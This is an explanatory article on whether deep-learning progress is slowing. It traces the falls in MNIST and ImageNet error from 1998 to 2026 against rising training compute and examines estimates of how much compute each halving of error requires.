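# Is compute-driven progress in deep learning slowing? The evidence of MNIST and ImageNet

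## What is the argument that deep learning is slowing?

Deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that fits large neural networks to data, came to prominence in 2012, when a neural network easily won a yearly contest to name the objects in photographs from the ImageNet dataset. The best systems' error rates on ImageNet and on MNIST, an older collection of handwritten digits, fell for years and then levelled off, while researchers used far more computing for each new generation. From about 2017, several writers took this pattern as a sign of diminishing returns and argued that progress would slow once growth in computing slowed.

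### Networks, tests and errors

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into an output, such as a score for every possible label. It does this through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. The parameters start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Training means running labelled examples through the network, measuring how far each output is from the correct label, and adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The 2012 winner, now usually known as AlexNet, had 60 million parameters, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the contest's organisers, Russakovsky, Deng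 and colleagues.

With that many parameters, a network can come close to memorising its training examples, so a low error on them is poor evidence that it will do well on new ones. Researchers therefore keep a separate test set out of training and report the error on that. A benchmark is a shared training set and test set with an agreed way of scoring. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), ImageNet was influential because its shared test let research groups compare their designs directly, and its size alone would not have been enough.

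MNIST dates from the early 1990s. It contains 70,000 grey-scale images of single handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Employees of the US Census Bureau and American high-school students wrote the digits. There are only ten possible answers, and a model with an error rate of 0.2% gets 20 of the test images wrong.

ImageNet is a much harder test. The full collection has more than 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories, but in the debate over slowing progress, "ImageNet" nearly always means the smaller set made for the contest, which began in 2010. The version used from 2012 has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (for tuning a model before the real test) and 100,000 test images. Many of the classes are similar, including 120 breeds of dog. The organisers gathered the pictures from Flickr and search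 engines, paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the right object, and kept the test labels secret.

Each picture has one label, which creates a difficulty for scoring. A photograph with the label "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a model has no way of knowing which of the two the labellers had in mind. Russakovsky and colleagues therefore let a model make five guesses and count it as right if any of them matches. Write $d_{ij} = 0$ if the $j$-th guess for image $i$ matches the label and $d_{ij} = 1$ if it does not. Over $N$ test images the top-5 error is then

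$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} d_{ij}$$

with $j$ running from 1 to 5. Top-1 error counts only the guess in which the model has most confidence, so it can never be lower than top-5 error and is usually a good deal higher. The organisers found that both measures ranked the contestants in the same order and from 2012 used top-5 alone. Later papers often give top-1, and an ImageNet figure means little until one knows which of the two it is.

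### Counting computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Many papers do not report the total. One way to estimate it, used in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), is to multiply the number of processors by the speed of each and by the training time. Ten chips that each perform $10^{14}$ operations a second could perform about $8.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in ten days. The true figure would be lower, since no program keeps its chips busy all the time. The largest training runs of 2025 likely passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's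 blog summary of that report.

Quantities with such a range need a logarithmic scale, on which multiplying by the same number always covers the same distance, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Suppose that error halves each year, from 16% to 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%. On an ordinary scale progress seems to slow, because the yearly drop shrinks from eight points to one, but on a logarithmic scale the same numbers form a straight line.

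If a graph of error against compute is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, the relation is a power law, which means multiplying compute by a fixed factor always multiplies error by a fixed factor. Halving the error therefore always requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If that factor is 10, getting from 16% to 8% error takes ten times the compute, and getting from 16% to 1% takes ten thousand times.

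### The argument in four premises

Put together from its various authors, the argument looks like this:

1. Past gains came largely from more computing.
2. Each further cut in error costs more computing than the last.
3. Safety-critical uses, such as driving, need error far below today's.
4. Computing cannot keep growing exponentially.

Therefore progress will slow, quite possibly before the technology is good enough for the uses that most depend on it.

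Besides using more compute, researchers lower error by finding better network designs and training methods, which reach the same error with less compute. This is called algorithmic progress. If it produced most of the past gains, a shortage of compute would matter much less than the argument implies.

Reducing error requires more computation partly because it usually takes more training examples and a larger network to absorb them. Thompson and colleagues point out that the computation needed for training grows with the product of the two, so doubling both quadruples it.

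Driving is relevant to the argument because an error rate that is harmless in one setting is intolerable in another. Mislabeling one picture in fifty matters little in a photo album, but a car that overlooks one pedestrian in fifty is unusable. The car also has to deal with distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, such as images of a snowstorm or a kind of road missing from the training set. Error on a benchmark can then be a poor guide to error on the street, and usually understates it.

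Exponential growth in compute means that the amount doubles at regular intervals, and the length of the interval is the doubling time. Faster chips account for part of the past growth. Thompson and colleagues argue that much of the rest came from running more chips for longer. In that case, the cost rises about as fast as the compute, and no company can keep doubling its budget every few months for long.

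Suppose error follows the power law $E = kC^{-a}$, where $C$ is training compute and $k$ and $a$ are positive constants. Halving the error then takes $2^{1/a}$ times as much compute. If compute doubles every $T$ months, error halves every $T/a$ months, and this pace holds as long as $T$ stays the same. For example, if halving the error takes 10 times as much compute, that is about 3.3 doublings. Error then halves about every 20 months if compute doubles every six months, but only about every 80 months if compute doubles every two years.

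So progress slows when compute grows more slowly, not just because each improvement takes much more compute. Better algorithms can offset this slowdown. If every year they halve the compute needed to reach a given error, then error in this example would keep halving every 40 months even if nobody ever used more compute than today. The argument therefore also has to assume that better algorithms will not make up for the slower growth in compute, which none of its four premises states.

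The claim about safety-critical uses is relevant to how much a slowdown would matter, but this calculation doesn't use it. If today's error were already low enough for everything people want to do, a slowdown would be mainly of academic interest.

### Who has made it

Sarah Constantin, who blogs as srconstantin, surveyed progress in games, vision, speech and language in January 2017 and described performance on both MNIST and ImageNet as levelling off. Her survey is a source of evidence for the argument that deep learning is slowing, but she soon withdrew the word "slowing" because accuracy cannot pass 100%. In *more on progress in image recognition* (2017), she judged that the returns to extra computing were more or less constant.

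Filip Piekniewski, who was working on his own vision architecture, went much further. In *AI winter is well on its way* (2018), he forecast another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding like those the field had been through before. He argued that image classification had pretty much saturated at a hundred times AlexNet's compute, that more compute achieved little without far more data, and that deep learning's failure was most visible in self-driving cars. He gave no date, and compared predicting the winter to predicting a stock-market crash. In a follow-up that October, *AI winter* (2018), he reported that the essay had received nearly a quarter of a million views.

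Thompson and colleagues made the most systematic case. They reviewed 1,058 research papers in five areas, including image classification and machine translation, and concluded that progress "along current lines" was becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. Theory predicts that compute grows with the fourth power of performance, and in the 2022 revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* they treat this as "just a lower bound". In the same year phdead, a doctoral student writing on the forum LessWrong, argued that companies had used up the easy gains from hardware and money, and that research was slowing despite the impressive results.

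These authors disagree about whether extra compute still helps. Piekniewski thought it had more or less stopped helping with images, while Thompson and colleagues thought it still helped and saw the dependence on it as the problem. In principle, the difference could be tested by giving a laboratory a thousand times the budget. On Piekniewski's view, its image classifier would hardly improve unless the data grew too, whereas on the other view it would improve, but at a ruinous cost. Piekniewski foresaw a bust. Thompson and colleagues expected the expense to push researchers towards methods that need less computing, perhaps a healthy change of direction.

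### What "slowing" can mean

People disagree partly because "slowing" can mean at least three things: that scores are rising more slowly, that each gain requires more resources, or that new ideas are appearing less often. They often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Scores on any fixed benchmark must eventually rise more slowly, because error cannot fall below zero. In practice, some labels are wrong or ambiguous, so even the best possible model would have some error, called the error floor. Once the best scores approach this floor, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer separates better models from worse ones. A flat curve can therefore mean either that models have stopped improving or that the benchmark can no longer measure their improvement.

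Whether each gain takes more compute is a separate question from whether progress is slowing. For example, if each cut of ten percentage points in a benchmark's error took ten times the compute, and the field multiplied its training compute by ten every year, error would still fall by ten points a year.

| Year | Training compute (units) | Error | Extra compute for that year's gain (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
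| 0 | 1 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 10 | 40% | 9 |
| 2 | 100 | 30% | 90 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 20% | 900 |

The last ten points cost a hundred times as much extra compute as the first ten, and yet error falls by exactly ten points every year. Somebody who looked only at the error column would see no slowdown at all, and somebody who looked only at the bills would see a crisis. If the field could afford a tenfold increase only every second year, the same relation between compute and error would give five points a year on average. (The example cannot run for long: two more steps would bring the error to zero.)

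The supply of new ideas is the hardest of these to measure, so the evidence for a shortage is thin. Piekniewski's impression was that papers were becoming less "revolutionary" and more "evolutionary". He also noted that Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher, had gone from 0.8 tweets a day in 2016 to under 0.3 in the first months of 2018, but one person's tweeting is weak evidence about the field. phdead's case was more substantial. The large models of 2022 rested mainly on three techniques from 2018 or earlier: the transformer (a network design that makes very efficient use of modern chips), a method of splitting one model across many chips, and training on data without human labels.

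Even if that is right, scores could still improve. When a reader objected that systems had plainly become much more powerful, phdead replied that the post was about research innovations. Both can be true, and together they suggest that recent gains came more from computing than from ideas. But if a few old ideas can produce several years of improvement, one new idea may be enough to produce several more.

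## How did error on MNIST and ImageNet fall, and with how much computing?

Between 1998 and 2013 the lowest error on MNIST fell from 0.7% to 0.21%. In the ImageNet contest, the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. Many of the training runs behind the landmark results took between two days and two weeks, while the hardware grew from one ordinary processor in 1998 to about a thousand specialised chips by 2019.

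### MNIST on ordinary processors, 1998 to 2006

Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T published the early MNIST results in 1998, and their best systems were convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides a small filter, say five pixels square, across the image and applies the same few parameters at every position. If it learns to detect a slanted stroke in one corner, it can detect that stroke anywhere. It also needs far fewer parameters than a network that connects every pixel separately to every unit in the next layer.

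The best known of these networks, LeNet-5, had about 60,000 parameters. It misclassified 0.95% of the test digits after training on the original images and 0.8% after the group added randomly shifted, stretched, squeezed and slanted copies. Training took two to three days on a single 200 MHz processor. Three smaller networks used together did slightly better, at 0.7%, after the group trained the later ones on digits that the earlier ones had got wrong or classified differently from each other.

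For comparison, *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits* (LeCun and Cortes) lists error rates of 12% for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixels, and 5.0% for a program that finds the most similar training image and copies its label. Even these simple methods got most digits right, and nearly all the improvement on MNIST after 1998 involved fewer than one digit in a hundred.

Support vector machines were a serious rival to convolutional networks on MNIST. A support vector machine places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side, and it has no stack of layers to train. In 1998 its error was 0.8%, the same as LeNet-5's. In 2002 DeCoste and Schölkopf reduced this to 0.56% by straightening the digits and adding copies shifted by up to two pixels.

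A year later Patrice Simard and colleagues lowered the record to 0.4% with a convolutional network and a better kind of distortion, called "elastic", which moves neighbouring pixels by slightly different amounts, roughly as a trembling hand would. LeCun and Cortes's list includes results for the same type of network with different training images. A plain network with 800 hidden units had an error rate of 1.6% with the original images, 1.1% with shifts, slants and stretches, and 0.7% with elastic distortion. Changing to elastic distortion cut the error of Simard's convolutional network from 0.6% to 0.4%.

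Distorting images is an easy way to get more training data, and it can take little extra computing. When LeCun's group added distorted digits, it kept the length of training the same, at 20 passes of 60,000 images, so reducing the error from 0.95% to 0.8% took little more computing than making the copies. But taking advantage of an unlimited supply of distorted digits requires a larger network and many more passes, and few laboratories had the computing power for that in 2003.

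Then the record error rate hardly moved for years. In 2006 Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues got 0.39%, one fewer error per 10,000 digits than the previous record, with a convolutional network whose layers they had first trained without labels. Anyone who plotted the record in 2009 would have seen a plateau and might well have taken it for the lowest achievable error.

### Graphics cards and committees, 2010 to 2013

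The plateau ended when researchers moved training to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games that do many simple multiplications at once. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, dropped both the convolutional design and the training without labels. They trained large, plain networks and deformed the whole training set afresh before every pass, so that a network rarely trained on the same image twice. Their best network had 12.1 million parameters and an error of 0.35%.

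It trained for 114.5 hours on one GTX 280 card. The card did the main calculations about 40 times as fast as the computer's processor, which would therefore have needed about six months for the same run. Cireşan and colleagues also trained four other networks, and the comparison is useful because little else varied:

| Parameters (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
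| 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 8.86 (nine equal hidden layers) | 107.7 | 0.44% |

Across the first four rows, training time rose about fivefold and errors fell from 49 to 35. The network in the last row trained for nearly as long as the best one but did worse than a smaller network trained for 66.7 hours, so the shape of the network also mattered. Cireşan and colleagues still gave most of the credit to hardware, writing that its progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

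Cireşan and colleagues used more than two thousand times as much compute as LeNet-5 had in 1998. LeNet-5 has about 340,000 connections and processed 1.2 million images during training. Each connection takes about six operations per image: two to compute the output, two to trace the error back and two to adjust the parameter. That makes roughly $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP. Cireşan and colleagues put their total at more than $10^{15}$ parameter updates per network, which at six operations each is more than $6 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP. Error fell from 0.8% to 0.35%, while training time less than doubled. Much of the extra compute was needed because their network did not use convolution, since Simard's convolutional network had reached 0.4% seven years earlier.

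The next gains came from averaging the outputs of several networks. The networks make partly different mistakes, so a committee of them usually makes fewer errors than its individual members. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reached 0.31% error on MNIST with a committee of plain networks, and a committee of convolutional networks reached 0.27% later that year.

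Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, then averaged the outputs of 35 convolutional networks and got an error of 0.23%. They made seven versions of the digits, six of them with every digit rescaled to a fixed width, and trained five networks on each version. One network took almost 14 hours to train, so the committee of 35 needed about 490 hours, or 20 days on a single card. The individual networks had an average error of 0.44%, slightly worse than Simard's single network of 2003, so nearly all of the gain came from combining them. Enlarging the committee to 60 networks did not help, as it made 24 errors compared with 23 for the committee of 35.

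In 2013 a committee of only five networks reached 0.21% error on MNIST. According to *MNIST-NET10* (2020), an overview of such committees, the five networks shared one design, DropConnect, but saw the training images in different orders. DropConnect switches off a random selection of connections at each training step, which makes it harder for a network to memorise its examples.

### The best MNIST result since 2013

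*MNIST-NET10* lists later committees with errors of 0.19%, 0.17% and 0.13%, and proposes another with 0.1%. An, Lee and colleagues (2020) reported the lowest error, 0.09% or nine wrong digits, in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*. They trained 30 networks for each of three small convolutional designs with different filter sizes. Nine networks then voted in two rounds, first within each design and then between designs.

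An and colleagues got nine errors by picking the networks that had scored best on the test images, which defeats the purpose of keeping a test set apart. When they drew the members at random, the same kind of committee made about 19 errors on average, compared with a little over 30 for a single network. Even 19 is slightly too low, because they saved each network at the point in training when its test score was highest. By that fairer measure, the method improved on the 2013 record by about two errors.

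| Year | System | Error | Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | LeNet-5, distorted images | 0.8% | one 200 MHz processor | 2–3 days |
| 1998 | Committee of three LeNet-4 networks | 0.7% | ordinary processor | – |
| 2002 | Support vector machine, shifted images | 0.56% | ordinary processor | – |
| 2003 | Convolutional network, elastic distortion | 0.40% | ordinary processor | – |
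| 2006 | Convolutional network, first trained without labels | 0.39% | ordinary processor | – |
| 2010 | Plain network, 12.1 million parameters | 0.35% | one GPU | 114.5 hours |
| 2011 | Committee of plain networks | 0.31% | GPU | – |
| 2012 | Committee of 35 convolutional networks | 0.23% | GPU | almost 14 hours per network |
| 2013 | Committee of five DropConnect networks | 0.21% | GPU | – |
| 2020 | Committee of nine networks, random members | about 0.19% | – | 150 passes per network |
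| 2020 | The same, members picked by test score | 0.09% | – | 150 passes per network |

### The ImageNet contest, 2010 to 2017

The winners of the first two ImageNet contests used support vector machines rather than deep networks. The inputs were features that people had designed by hand, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch of a photograph. Russakovsky and colleagues, the organisers, recorded winning top-5 errors of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

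In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a convolutional network with eight layers of parameters, in the ImageNet contest. It took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 gaming cards. Five such networks combined had a top-5 error of 16.4%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*. Their winning entry, which also used ImageNet photographs from outside the contest's training set, had an error of 15.3%. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%.

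Within two years nearly every serious entrant used a convolutional network, and the main way to improve one was to add layers. In 2014 GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network from Google, won with an error of 6.7%, and VGG, a 19-layer network from Oxford, followed at 7.3%. Training one VGG network took two to three weeks on four GPUs.

Beyond about 20 layers, however, plain networks got worse, even on their own training images. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft solved this in 2015 with ResNet. They added each block's input to its output, so that a block only had to learn a correction, and a block that learned none passed its input on unchanged. This let them train a network with 152 layers. Several of these networks combined reached an error of 3.57%. The 152-layer network still needs fewer operations per image than VGG, so some of the fall in error in these years came from better design, with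 similar or less computing per image.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% | hand-designed features |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | better hand-designed features |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% (15.3% with extra data) | deep convolutional network on GPUs |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | refinements of AlexNet |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 22 layers |
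| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 152 layers, with shortcuts |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | committee of several existing designs |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | small modules that reweight the network's features |

Most of the deep-learning entries in this table are committees of several networks. The organisers retired the classification track after 2017, by which time its job as a benchmark was "essentially done", according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*.

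### Why convolutional networks won only in 2012

An existing kind of network was enough for all of this. LeCun's group had trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, in three days on a workstation, and by the late 1990s banks were using its successors to read cheques. It took about two decades from 1989 for the approach to outperform other methods at classifying photographs.

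Speed was the main obstacle. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that an ordinary processor of 2011 was more than 60,000 times as fast as one from 1991, and that well-written GPU code gave another factor of 50 to 100, for a combined factor of at least three million in twenty years. Their Chinese-character network, which trained on almost a million images, took a few days with GPUs and would have taken more than a year without them. AlexNet would also have been impractical without GPUs. It took about eleven GPU-days to train, which at the fortyfold speed-up from the 2010 MNIST work would have been more than a year on a single ordinary processor, and researchers usually have to train many networks before one works.

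A shortage of data also held back neural networks. LeNet-5's test error fell each time LeCun's group doubled the training set, from 15,000 digits to 30,000 and then 60,000, and in 1998 they expected more data to reduce the error further. AlexNet had a thousand times as many parameters as LeNet-5 and would have memorised a small training set, but ImageNet supplied about 1.2 million labelled photographs. On small datasets, a support vector machine was nearly as accurate and much easier to train, so most researchers had little reason to switch to neural networks.

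Programming GPUs also became much easier. Until 2007, as Cireşan and colleagues recount, anyone who wanted to use a GPU for anything other than graphics had to recast the problem as a series of drawing operations. That year NVIDIA released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a language similar to C. Krizhevsky used it to write fast convolution code, which he later published so other groups didn't have to write their own.

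Better training methods also helped, and they required comparatively little computing. The most important was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each training step so that no unit can rely on particular others. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which came out a few months before the contest, dropout in one layer cut the error of a 1,000-class convolutional network from 48.6% to 42.4% without changing the number of layers.

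Changing the minds of researchers who worked on photographs took fast code, a big network and the patience to train it on the full ImageNet dataset. GPUs alone were not enough, since Cireşan's group had them in 2010 and set records on digits and traffic signs without persuading those researchers. The dataset alone was not enough either, since contestants had already used it for two years with hand-designed features.

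### ImageNet after the contest, 2017 to 2026

From about 2017, researchers mostly reported the top-1 error of a single network on the validation images, whose labels are public. On this stricter measure, AlexNet had an error of 40.7% and the 152-layer ResNet had 19.4%. ResNeXt-101, which splits each layer into parallel groups, reached 19.1% after training for more than ten days on eight GPUs.

The big increase in hardware came next, with Google's NoisyStudent. The researchers trained a "teacher" network on the labelled ImageNet photographs and used it to guess labels for some 300 million other pictures. They then trained a larger "student" network on both the real labels and the guesses, while distorting its images and switching off parts of it at random. They made the student the new teacher and repeated the process. Top-1 error fell to 11.6%, and the final round took six days on about 1,000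 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips for neural-network arithmetic.

Meta Pseudo Labels, also from Google, kept training the teacher as well, adjusting its guesses according to how well the student then did on labelled images. It reached 9.8% error after 11 days on 2,048 TPU cores. Each chip has two cores, so it used 1,024 chips, the same number as the previous method. Compute rose by a factor of just under two because training took longer.

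In 2022 CoCa, another Google model, reached 91.0% accuracy, an error of 9.0%. Google first trained it on about three billion loosely labelled images and nearly two billion captioned web pictures, which took about five days on 2,048 newer TPUs, and then trained it further on ImageNet. A year later another Google team reached 91.1% with a new training algorithm called Lion. There are isolated claims of slightly higher accuracy, but about 91% is the safest figure for the current record because several large models have separately reached it.

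The compute estimates below use Thompson and colleagues' method and assume that every chip ran at its top speed throughout. They are therefore upper bounds, and the true totals may be less than half the estimates.

| Year | Single network | Top-1 error | Hardware | Training time | Ceiling on compute (FLOP) | Extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 40.7% | 2 GPUs | 5–6 days | $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ | none |
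| 2015 | ResNet, 152 layers | 19.4% | GPUs | – | – | none |
| 2017 | ResNeXt-101 | 19.1% | 8 GPUs | over 10 days | $5 \times 10^{19}$ | none |
| 2019–20 | NoisyStudent | 11.6% | about 1,000 TPUs | 6 days | $7 \times 10^{22}$ | about 300 million, unlabelled |
| 2021 | Meta Pseudo Labels | 9.8% | 2,048 TPU cores | 11 days | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | about 300 million, unlabelled |
| 2022 | CoCa | 9.0% | 2,048 TPUs | about 5 days | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ | nearly 5 billion, loosely labelled or captioned |
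| 2026 | ViT-5-L | 14.0% | – | – | – | none |

The upper limit on computing used rises by a factor of about 40,000 from AlexNet to NoisyStudent. Using more chips for longer accounts for a factor of about 500, and faster chips account for the remaining factor of about 80.

The number of training images, in the last column of the table, matters as much as the compute. As long as everyone in the contest trained on the same images, a better score meant a better method or more computing. NoisyStudent, Meta Pseudo Labels and CoCa trained on hundreds or thousands of times as many images, in collections that Google has not released, so no outside group can work out how much of their lead is due to those images.

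Results without extra images have improved much more slowly. *ViT-5* (2026) describes a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to compare with which. Its large version reaches 86.0% top-1 accuracy after training from scratch on the contest's images alone, against 85.4% for the best earlier transformer and 85.5% for the best convolutional network of similar size. A larger model passed 87% without extra images in 2021. With the original training set alone, error has therefore fallen from 19.4% in 2015 to about 13%, and a good part of the further fall to 9% seems to have come from more data.

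### How well do people do?

*Introduction to Computer Vision* puts the top-5 error of a trained person at about 5%, which would make ResNet the first contest winner to beat a human. The number comes from Russakovsky and colleagues and describes one annotator, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images using a screen that showed all 1,000 classes with example pictures. He got 5.1% of them wrong, while GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same images wrong. A second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12% wrong.

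With 1,500 images the sampling error is about one percentage point either way, so ResNet, at 3.57%, probably did beat the better annotator. But more than a third of that annotator's mistakes were confusions between similar classes, such as breeds of dog, and about another quarter came from not noticing that the right class was on the list. A person who knew the list by heart and had studied dogs would do better. The comparison measures how well someone can learn an odd, tedious classification task in a short time, so it is weak evidence that networks see as well as people do.

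Estimates of human error on MNIST differ by a factor of more than seven. Cireşan and colleagues cite a figure of about 0.2%, so they called their 0.23% the first near-human result. *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (2022) cites a 1993 measurement of more than 1.5%, on the larger collection of digits from which MNIST comes. It also reports a test on EMNIST, a newer set from the same source, in which the researchers themselves still misread more than 1.5% after a few days of practice.

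The difference may lie partly in the images. Census workers wrote half of the MNIST test digits, and high-school students, whose writing was less neat, wrote the other half. If people misread 1.5% of the students' digits and none of the others, their error on the whole test set would be 0.75%. LeCun's networks had matched that rate in 1998, but machines took until about 2013 to match the 0.2% estimate of human error, so the date at which they equaled people on this simple task is uncertain by about 15 years.

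### How long did each halving take?

srconstantin, whose survey put the levelling-off of MNIST into the debate, wrote that error took five years to halve and then 20 years to halve again. The five years are right, from 0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% in 2003. The 20 years are too many, because the DropConnect committee reached 0.21% in 2013, only ten years after Simard's result.

For each measure, the table below lists an early error rate, then half of it, a quarter of it and so on, with the year in which the best system reached each level.

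| Measure | Starting point | First halving | Second halving | Third halving | Fourth halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST error | 0.8% (1998) | 0.4%: 2003 | 0.2%: 2013 (nearly, at 0.21%) | 0.1%: 2020, if one accepts selection by test score | – |
| ImageNet top-5 error | 28.2% (2010) | 14.1%: 2013 | 7.1%: 2014 | 3.5%: 2016 (ResNet just missed it in 2015) | 1.8%: by 2020, with extra data |
| ImageNet top-1 error, one network | 40.7% (2012) | 20.4%: 2015 | 10.2%: 2021, with extra data | 5.1%: not reached | – |

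In a correction to her post, srconstantin observed that the logarithm of ImageNet error had improved roughly in a straight line from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012. A straight line would mean that the error halved at regular intervals. The contest's winning error fell at least that fast until 2015, halving about every 16 months from 2012 to 2015. At the rate of improvement from 2015 to 2017, it would have taken three years to halve, so progress slowed even on a logarithmic scale.

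The decline in top-1 error slowed in the same way, as the first halving took three years and the second about six. Compute was growing faster by then. The compute ceilings in the table rise about thirtyfold from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, and more than two-thousandfold from ResNeXt-101 to Meta Pseudo Labels. A third halving would bring top-1 error to about 5%, which may be impossible for any model because some photographs are mislabelled or ambiguous.

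## How much more computing does each cut in error take?

Estimates of the increase in compute needed to halve the error on ImageNet range from about 30-fold to about 16,000-fold. The low estimate comes from experiments by a team that enlarged a single kind of network along with its training set, and the high one comes from comparing networks that many groups published over several years.

The record-holders fall in between. From AlexNet in 2012 to CoCa in 2022, top-1 error fell from 40.7% to 9.0%, just under 2.2 halvings, while the ceiling on training compute rose about 160,000-fold. That is an average of roughly 250 times the compute per halving, but the rate varied widely. A halving took 25 times the compute at the rate between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, about 23,000 times between ResNeXt-101 and NoisyStudent, and about 30 times between NoisyStudent and CoCa. So few models can't settle the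 question, particularly as they also differ in design and training images.

### The theoretical minimum

Thompson and colleagues start from a statistical result about root mean squared error, which measures how far a model's predictions typically miss. In general, this error can fall no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Opinion polls follow the same rule, so halving the margin of error requires interviewing four times as many people.

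Deep networks also tend to work best with more parameters than training examples, so on this account the parameters have to increase in step with the data. Halving the error then takes four times the examples and four times the parameters, and so sixteen times the training compute:

$$C \propto \text{parameters} \times n \propto n^2 \propto \left(\frac{1}{\text{error}}\right)^4$$

A simulation in both versions of the paper shows why flexible models need more data and computation. Only 10 of 1,000 possible inputs affect the outcome. A model restricted to those ten needs 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a model that considers all 1,000 needs 1,500. A penalty that pushes unneeded parameters towards zero reduces the 1,500 to 175, but it saves much less computation than data, because the program still has to work through all 1,000 parameters. Deep learning needs more computation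 than the restricted model, but it avoids the risk of an expert choosing the wrong inputs. If the expert gets one of the ten wrong, the restricted model soon stops improving, however much data it gets.

The fourth power may not be the minimum. In a footnote to their 2020 version, Thompson and colleagues relate a classifier's error rate to the mean squared error rather than its square root. The mean squared error can fall as fast as $1/n$, so halving it would take twice the data and only four times the compute. In the 2022 version, they argue that the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule also covers most of the measures that networks minimise in training. Either way, the theory gives only a lower limit, so it doesn't show how much more compute researchers have needed in practice.

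### What published models show

To find out, Thompson and colleagues collected results from published ImageNet models and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of error and compute:

$$\log(1/\text{error}) = \alpha + \beta \log C$$

The slope $\beta$ is the constant $a$ in the power law $E = kC^{-a}$. If performance is defined as 1/error, compute grows as performance raised to the power $1/\beta$. A shallower line has a smaller $\beta$, so this exponent is higher and each halving of error takes a larger increase in compute.

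The 2020 and 2022 versions of the paper report different exponents, partly because they measure different things. In 2020, Thompson and colleagues counted the operations that each of 51 models performs in a single pass. They found a slope of 0.11, and hence an exponent of 9. This measure leaves out the length of training, so a network that trains for twice as long gets the same count. They also estimated compute from hardware and training time, which gave an exponent of about 14, but only 13 models had enough information for this estimate.

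For the 2022 version, Thompson and colleagues had 80 models and counted the operations in the whole of training. The slope was 0.08, which gives an exponent of 12.5. Halving the error doubles performance, so the compute required rises by

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{E_1}{E_2}\right)^{12.5} = 2^{12.5} = 2^{12} \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4{,}096 \times 1.414 \approx 5{,}800$$

Ten times the compute would lower the error by only about 17%, for example from 20% to 16.6%.

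| Version | Measure of compute | Models | Exponent | 95% interval | Variation explained | Compute to halve error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | operations per pass | 51 | 9 | 7–13.9 | 43% | about 500 times |
| 2020 | hardware and training time | 13 | about 14 | – | 45% | about 16,000 times |
| 2022 | operations in all of training | 80 | 12.5 | 10.6–14.1 | 71% | about 5,800 times |
| 2022 | hardware and training time | 104 | 10.8 | 9.5–12.3 | 70% | about 1,800 times |

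Halving the error multiplies the compute required by two raised to the exponent, so small differences in the exponent matter a great deal. The interval around 12.5 corresponds to a range from about 1,500 to about 17,500 times the compute. Even rounding has an effect, since the paper's own table gives the exponent as 12.1, which would mean about 4,400 times the compute. Only 36 of the 104 models in the last row had hardware figures. Thompson and colleagues estimated the rest from operation counts, using a relation fitted to the 11 models that had both.

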